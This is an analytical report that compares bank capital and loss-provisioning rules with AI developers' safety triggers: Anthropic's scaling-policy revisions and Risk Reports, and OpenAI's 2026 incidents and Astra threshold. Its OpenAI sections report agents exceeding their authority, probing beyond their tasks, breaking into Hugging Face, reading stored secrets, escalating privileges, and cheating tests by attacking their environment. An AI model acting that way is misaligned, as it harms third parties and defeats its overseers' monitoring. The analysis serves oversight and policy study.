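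*CECL*, by Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, gives a theoretical reason for looser capital requirements under an expected-loss rule. If a bank reports its losses early, its regulator can intervene sooner and may be able to require less capital. However, this works only if the early estimates are precise enough or banks have little incentive to take excessive risks. In the spring of 2020 the estimates were very imprecise, so the theory offers little support for relaxing requirements then.

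The less charitable reading is that banks accepted the rule until it became expensive and then escaped it. Chicago Booth's *Crisis should not delay stricter accounting rules* describes how banks complained that CECL would hit their capital, and Congress then inserted a one-paragraph delay into an 880-page law. The delay came less than three months after the rule took effect. Congress extended it in December 2020, when allowances at CECL banks had been falling since the summer, so a sudden need for higher provisions can't have been the only reason.

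Which reading fits better depends on the measure. Capital relief suspended the main consequence of higher loss estimates, a reduction in regulatory capital, but kept the estimates public. Banks still published their provisions, and the Basel Committee required them to disclose their capital ratios with and without the relief, so investors could see the estimated losses. The relief also had an end date. This looks like sensible flexibility, although banks that expect the same help next time have less reason to build up their own capital.

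Banks that used the option to delay CECL did not have to report their lifetime losses at all, so the warning itself was lost. The practices the ECB criticised in December were worse in one respect, because a bank that quietly raises its threshold still appears to be following the rule. Outsiders would be in the same position if an AI developer raised a capability threshold just as a model approached it. If the developer instead published the test result and openly postponed the safeguard, outsiders could at least judge the decision.

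## Anthropic: from capability thresholds to risk reports

Like bank supervisors in 2020, Anthropic has had to choose between enforcing an increasingly burdensome rule and rewriting it. In September 2023 it became the first AI developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required Anthropic to take specified actions if a model reached certain capability thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the most burdensome of these requirements, before declaring that any model had reached the relevant thresholds, and committed to reporting regularly on the overall level of risk.

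### Thresholds, safeguard levels and an implied pause

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a set level of capability, Anthropic had to introduce a stricter package of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Each level had a deployment standard to guard against misuse by customers and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and higher levels largely blank, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

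The third level mainly concerned models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) includes its October 2024 plans for the safeguards at this level. Classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers, would block dangerous exchanges as they happened. Slower monitoring would look for dangerous exchanges the classifiers had missed, and staff would patch newly discovered jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions.

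Anthropic was supposed to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time. In the version in force in May 2025, it described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund interpret this as an implied promise to pause, but they note an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy made the clause much broader, letting Anthropic lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

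In the first year of testing, Anthropic finished one round three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a capable model look weaker than it is. The policy called for a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic had no method for confidently predicting that far ahead. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

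### May 2025: safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level of safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model needed them, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model was below the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), Anthropic said that its models now pass most of the capability tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low. It added that passing these tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either.

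When a model had clearly approached a threshold but tests could not establish whether the model had crossed it, Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution. The 30-day backstop in IFRS 9 also favours caution when there is doubt, whereas the incurred-loss rule made banks wait for evidence.

This trigger could take effect before anyone had misused the model. Anthropic itself decided that the trigger had been met, and the resulting work was demanding but manageable. The company reports that it could introduce the third level alone and at reasonable cost. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had earlier written the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments, believes that without something like the policy the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks. He is less sure that this was the best use of so much effort.

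Nobody knows whether the alarm was justified. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. More than nine months after the activation, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The security half of the package reflects less well on Anthropic, which made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, the company changed a footnote so that the third level no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Karnofsky thinks it would have been unrealistic, in the time available, to stop technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He may well be right, and Anthropic published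 the change with a marked-up comparison, unlike the banks that quietly raised their thresholds in 2020. But if a company narrows its standard when the deadline arrives, outsiders learn less from hearing that it has met the standard.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a capability threshold, it could introduce the safeguards and use the test results to convince governments and other developers to do the same. This mattered most at the higher levels, where Anthropic didn't expect to be able to put the safeguards in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers the level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

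The test results did not provide that kind of evidence. Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. A company can take precautions in this zone, but it will struggle to convince a sceptical government with tests that its own staff find inconclusive.

The same problem arose with AI research. Under the old policy, a model would cross one of the thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Unlike with biological weapons, it did not formally treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Instead, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which covered some of the same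 ground as the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

### The incentive not to declare

Karnofsky's second problem with the old policy was that an honest assessment could have severe consequences for the company. In early 2026 the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would cross the higher thresholds for weapons and for AI research. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except pausing development, perhaps for years, or something nearly as drastic. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

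A hypothetical example shows why the precautionary approach of May 2025 might not have survived. A developer's testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The developer can afford to assume that it has if that means $50 million of extra safeguards, but will want much stronger evidence first if it means a year's pause and $20 billion in lost sales. Everyone who runs the tests will know this. Euro-area banks with little capital to spare had a milder version of this incentive, and they left slightly more of their weakening loans out of stage 2.

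Karnofsky's account is a rare admission from inside a company that a trigger was putting pressure on the measurements it depended on. But he was also arguing for a change he had advocated for about a year, so he had reason to emphasise the old policy's faults.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

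| Subject | Policy before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Third-level safeguards once a model reaches the threshold | Anthropic keeps at least these safeguards, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment by Anthropic at higher thresholds | A recommendation to the industry |
| Automated AI research | A case that the company has reduced misalignment risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues the relevant goals on its public list; it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety |
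| Safeguards not ready | An implied pause, with an escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Overall level of risk | A pilot report in 2025 | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The public list is the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its goals are not binding, but Anthropic publicly grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. In February the company had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October. This is some evidence that a target can motivate a company without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic chose this target because it looked achievable.

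Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But the starting point for future safeguards changed. Anthropic used to start from strong measures that it could weaken if competitors were careless, while under the new policy it starts from weaker measures and will strengthen them if competitors do so too or if it has a clear lead.

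Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, it clarified the new threshold for AI research, which is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic explained that progress in AI capabilities as a whole must double, not just researchers' productivity, as some readers had thought. Doubling overall progress is probably harder, since it also depends on computing power and the time experiments take. Anthropic also stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still the newest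 listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

### How a Risk Report reaches its verdict

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and internal ones that might pose significant extra risk. For each threat, the company considers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well its safeguards work. It then rates the risk in words. If it decides to go ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report.

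Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The report's contents list sets out eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour, and that if it did, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The other threats are automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic treats less formally, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the report.

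A chain of judgements like this is sensitive to small disagreements. Suppose one analyst estimates a 2% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, a 10% chance that it would then attempt something catastrophic, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. The probability of catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40, or 0.08%. An equally careful analyst who doubles each figure gets 0.64%, eight times as much. As with a bank's overlay for a new risk, there is no record of past cases that can show which estimate is right.

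Anthropic's risk ratings have at least become less favorable to the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from misaligned models in the summer of 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has now raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, and revised its earlier rating of that risk for the worse. The company had therefore activated the right safeguards without making sure they fully worked.

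No rating automatically obliges Anthropic to act, so these changes did not trigger a new set of safeguards, whereas crossing a threshold would have. Dropping the thresholds removed the cliff effect, but it left no set point at which the company must act.

### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed several of these assessments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

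Their agreement may therefore not last long, since each new model is likely to be more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested.

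The review was fairly lightweight. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact their text or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access for its work on automated research. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February report, it had already complained that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

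Readers cannot fully check this conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

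### A threshold met by forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after those reviews, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its coming share sale that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

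A forecast had therefore triggered a capability threshold before the company had observed the ability in any model. Banks are supposed to act on forecasts in the same way, by moving a loan to stage 2 before the borrower misses a payment, but they often fail to. In version 3.0, the company had promised only to pursue the relevant goals on its Roadmap, so the consequence was modest.

The timing fits Karnofsky's account of the incentives. Anthropic was willing to declare an important threshold early once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. But one case can't establish that his account is right, and there are other explanations. Anthropic's models had improved a great deal since February, and a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves known risks out of its prospectus.

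### The dispute over the pause

Critics accuse Anthropic of going back on its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the abandoned commitments include one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He asks to what extent the company broke promises and had benefited from people who acted on them. Some employees and supporters had understood the policy as a binding constraint, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. If a company gains trust by promising to make a sacrifice, then drops the promise before it has to make one, every later promise becomes less believable, including the promise to publish candid Risk Reports.

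Anthropic replies that it changed the policy openly, before reaching the highest thresholds, and that a pause by one company would mostly help less careful competitors. Karnofsky adds that governments would probably not see a pause as a warning while the evidence is ambiguous. He also thinks that no leading developer would have paused significantly because of such a policy, and that it was better to admit this.

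Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, but came to agree with much of this. They saw three options. Anthropic could keep its commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. The second would have given the company an incentive to argue that its models added little to the risk, even if they added a lot. They prefer the third, but think something valuable was lost. An actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, unlike a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable but defends releasing the model. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

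The new approach has revealed information that a capability threshold would probably have missed, because it concerns how Anthropic works rather than what a model can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses alarming disclosures from August, including that agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources and that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but is now moderately positive about them.

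Anthropic has also shown that it can slow down without a rule requiring it. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, after a series of misalignment incidents, the company reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. It was responding to those incidents rather than to a Risk Report, and it decided for itself how much to slow down.

Cotra's main objection, which applies to the reports, is that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She argues that outside reviewers should therefore publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can and let other scientists judge it. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard this will be when the best evidence is also commercially valuable.

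Williams and Freund make the related criticism that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They argue that if the underlying problem is competition, the company should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Its chief executive did set out principles for legislation in November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). They also suggest less demanding commitments that Anthropic could make alone, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals and board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability level.

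## OpenAI in 2026: a break-in and a capability threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was running an internal test when its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Within three weeks, in August, the company found that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Unlike Anthropic's revised threshold for AI research, this one still required the company to hold back work.

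Both events happened at the same company and concerned the same danger, so they allow an unusually close comparison of observed harm and estimated risk as triggers. However, the break-in came first and probably affected how OpenAI responded to the threshold, which confounds the comparison.

### From the first warnings to the disclosures

Most of the dates before August come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The source for the 27 June alert is Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report.

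| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission and an agent using an unauthorised message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal service |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents regain access to the internet |
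| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level, and announces this the next day |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it will revise the Preparedness Framework |
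| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had put on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is at the Critical level and describes how it will release the model |
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines on safety cases for training |
| 16 October | Four more disclosures bring the total to 19 |

OpenAI began halting the tests eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face, and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intruders itself. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets,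 including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools.

OpenAI had at least two near misses before the break-in that could have served as incident triggers. If staff had been required to stop the test after the alert of 27 June, it would have ended two weeks before the break-in. Staff had also seen the message board in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July investigation did not know about it, so they fixed the overloaded service and let the tests resume. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

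OpenAI had acted on a separate, smaller incident. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

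### Why nobody was watching the agents

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test. It wanted to measure how well the models could attack computer systems, so it switched off the classifiers that stop customers from using them for this, according to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). A model that refuses to attack anything would look harmless however capable it was. But a model without those safeguards needs closer supervision, and OpenAI was not monitoring these agents as closely as it could have.

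Before the break-in, OpenAI already used AI systems to check a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts, for signs of trouble. OpenAI says it had concentrated these monitors on the activities it considered riskiest, which were large training runs and its own staff's use of its best models. It did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

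That judgement was an estimate of risk, even if nobody put a number on it, and it was too low. A made-up example shows why such a mistake can last. Suppose monitoring a test costs $200,000. If the company thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the agents will escape and do $20 million of damage, the expected harm is $20,000 and monitoring looks like a waste of money. If the model is more capable than the company realises and the chance is really 5%, the expected harm is $1 million and monitoring is worth the money. The best way to discover the error would be to watch the agents, but the company has decided not to because its estimate is so low.

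When OpenAI later reviewed the training of the internal model that was mainly responsible, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and exchanged unauthorised messages during one training run. In some cases they had been rewarded for such probing. A risk estimate that drew on those trends might have risen in May or June.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but while investigating, the company made its monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the ones it had in early July might have done worse. The alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

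The capability threshold had not been triggered for this model either. The first model that OpenAI designated as Critical was Astra, a month later, although OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and its Critical level also covers internal models. The company was running the July test partly to find out what its models could do and which safeguards they needed, so the break-in happened during the kind of measurement that a capability threshold depends on. Estimating whether a borrower will default carries no comparable danger.

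### "Cannot rule out"

A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models at High, the level below Critical. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in.

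OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert advice. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says Astra's results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI treated this uncertainty as enough reason to act. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

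Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. The requirement had no fixed period. Each Astra project could resume once it met the new standard, and a significant number were still waiting on 18 August.

The confirmation came on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and found two previously unknown flaws during it. In expert-led assessments, it also found and exploited new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected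 operating system.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it does not settle whether Astra met the definition. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI says it reached its conclusion from all the evidence together. The company had to use judgement, and it chose the more cautious reading even though that was expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

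The threshold was triggered before customers had access to Astra, but after related models had misbehaved. OpenAI stresses that Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but Axios reports that on 19 July another internal model from the same family used material other agents had left behind to give itself administrator access to an OpenAI system.

### The terms of release

OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for it to release Astra. The framework leaves this decision to the company, although OpenAI had said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

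OpenAI's plan, announced on 1 September, would at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a version that refused more requests, with stricter limits on accounts that looked risky. Monitors would also interrupt a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called it the most capable model it had made broadly available.

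A test of attempts to trick Astra into helping with attacks supported the decision. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also relied on classifiers and on monitoring accounts.

The second result came from a test that OpenAI designed after the break-in. Models were given the hardest tasks from the July evaluation in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. An incident involving one model had therefore improved the way OpenAI measured the next. The result is encouraging, but a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI tells its researchers to look for this problem.

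### Which trigger caused what

OpenAI's posts make it possible to trace most of its measures to one trigger or the other.

| Measure | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to research in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools | Incident | It began immediately after the break-in |
| Two-week pause in training models for release | Incident | It probably began before the Astra finding |
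| Hold on a large training run until 28 August | Unclear | OpenAI gives both events as reasons for slowing down |
| Monitoring of training and tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the incident | It covers models below the Critical level and closes the gap that the break-in exposed |
| Monitoring of all other work in which Astra uses tools | Threshold | OpenAI added it after the Astra finding |
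| Pause of Astra work without stricter security | Threshold | The framework required it |
| Restricted access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities | Threshold | It applies to the model that reached the Critical level |
| Revision of the Preparedness Framework | Both | OpenAI cites both events |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks. It seems to have been a response to the break-in rather than to the Astra finding. On 18 August OpenAI mentioned the pause after describing both, which makes it sound as if both had caused it, but it described the pause as already finished. A two-week pause that ended by 18 August must have started by 4 August, two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. The September post also says that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make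 the training systems more secure.

The causes of the longer hold cannot be separated in the same way. The large run was meant to train future versions of Astra, so both the weak security exposed in July and the abilities measured in August were good reasons to delay it.

No one can know how OpenAI would have handled Astra without the break-in. Its staff had just seen what an underestimated model could do, and the company was under public scrutiny. But in June 2025, without a comparable incident, it had strengthened its safeguards when its models approached the High level for biology. It would probably have done something about Astra anyway, but it might have been slower to say that it could not rule out the Critical level.

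The incident disrupted more work than the threshold did. It affected research on many models, and OpenAI had to review its projects one by one to decide which could safely resume. The threshold mostly affected Astra and other cybersecurity work, and OpenAI had decided in advance that a Critical model needed protection during development.

The response to the incident also reduced the threshold's cliff effect. By the time OpenAI classified Astra, it already had new security requirements and monitoring for less capable models, so moving up to the Critical level was a smaller step than it would have been in June.

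### Monitoring and a new default

Under the new monitoring, small detectors continuously examine the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which examine what the agent has done and why. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the problem looks like a serious security violation, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

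On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would require them to stop it unless they had a good reason to continue. Similarly, under the 30-day backstop in IFRS 9, a loan's credit risk is presumed to have risen significantly once payments are more than 30 days overdue, unless the bank can show otherwise.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the cost of the computing power used to run it. This estimate applies only to monitored models, although some reports implied that monitoring takes a fifth of the company's total computing power. For a test that uses $1 million of computing power, monitoring would add about $200,000. The added cost varies a lot between kinds of work.

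OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the environments in which models work. The break-in had shown that capability levels alone were not enough. A model that had not been rated Critical had done serious damage because of its goal, where it was running and how little supervision it had.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* six weeks later. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce safety documentation before they start or continue reinforcement learning on a frontier model, but it calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft. It was still working on a framework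 to formalise these practices.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes the intended process. The training team explains how it has trained the model to behave and how it will contain and monitor the model. A colleague then looks for weaknesses and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

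Under these guidelines, training should not begin until a safety case has satisfied senior staff, whereas under a capability threshold it continues by default until someone finds that a model has crossed the threshold. This could help with a model like the one in July, whose danger nobody had recognised, but only if the reviewers ask better questions than the people who decided that it didn't need monitoring. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, though the guidelines also let internal oversight bodies and auditors examine the evidence, and make leaders' performance reviews depend partly on safety.

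Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases (arguments that a model is safe) can restrain a company. He argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable of serious harm, so approval will depend on unprincipled judgements made under pressure to continue. He is discussing a system in which outside auditors can halt development, and his objection is stronger when the company's own executives make the decision. His other main objection, that blocking dangerous releases may come too late, applies less to OpenAI's guidelines because they cover training.

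OpenAI has also sought rules that would bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of agreed capability limits. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not set the first limit or define what would count as passing.

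### Incidents that came to light months later

The Hugging Face break-in became public within days because the victim noticed it, but many other incidents took much longer. In September, OpenAI published six cases, the first reports under a new disclosure system (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

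OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the new incidents critical, which refers to their severity and not to the capability level, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The total had reached 19 by October, and most of the cases dated from May or June.

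One concerned a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached it in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

These delays would weaken any rule that counted incidents. If a regulator had required a pause after three serious incidents in one quarter, the second quarter of 2026 might well have met that condition, but the regulator could not have known in June. OpenAI had already changed its monitoring by the time it published the ten cases of September and October. A pause at that point would have come at least two months after the break-in it might have prevented.

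An early count can also create false confidence. On 28 July OpenAI said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face break-in, and only a small number of cases in which models used other people's exposed credentials. The later incidents may not have been as serious as the break-in, but anyone who had treated the July list as complete would have badly underestimated how often agents were exceeding their authority.

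The number of reported incidents depends partly on how hard companies look for them. In the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A sudden rise in reports may therefore mean that agents are behaving worse, that companies are searching old records more carefully, or both. European supervisors likewise found unrecorded loan losses once they examined banks' books.

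The reports still affected what OpenAI did. On 29 September, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that the company had paused training of its latest models as evidence grew of agents entering sensitive systems and behaving unexpectedly. This was a second pause prompted by incidents, less than five weeks after the large run had restarted.

Outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI to tell them what happened. California sued the company over the break-in in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that caused most of the damage. In Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026), John Strand, who runs a security company, says AI companies warned everyone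 else about the need for safeguards and then failed to use them. He wants outside oversight. For the May and June incidents, an overseer would have needed access to OpenAI's own records, because in several cases even the company did not yet know what they contained.

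## What incidents and risk assessments trigger in law

Developers in California and the EU must report some AI incidents to a public office, and New York will require the same from January 2027. All three also require developers to assess the risks of their most powerful models beforehand. But an incident report rarely obliges anyone to stop, and the decision to hold back a model still rests mostly with the company that built it. When the US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, it did not apply a published threshold.

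### What companies must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. New York adopted nearly the same definitions in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

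*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* details these duties. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show that they comply.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
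|---|---|---|---|
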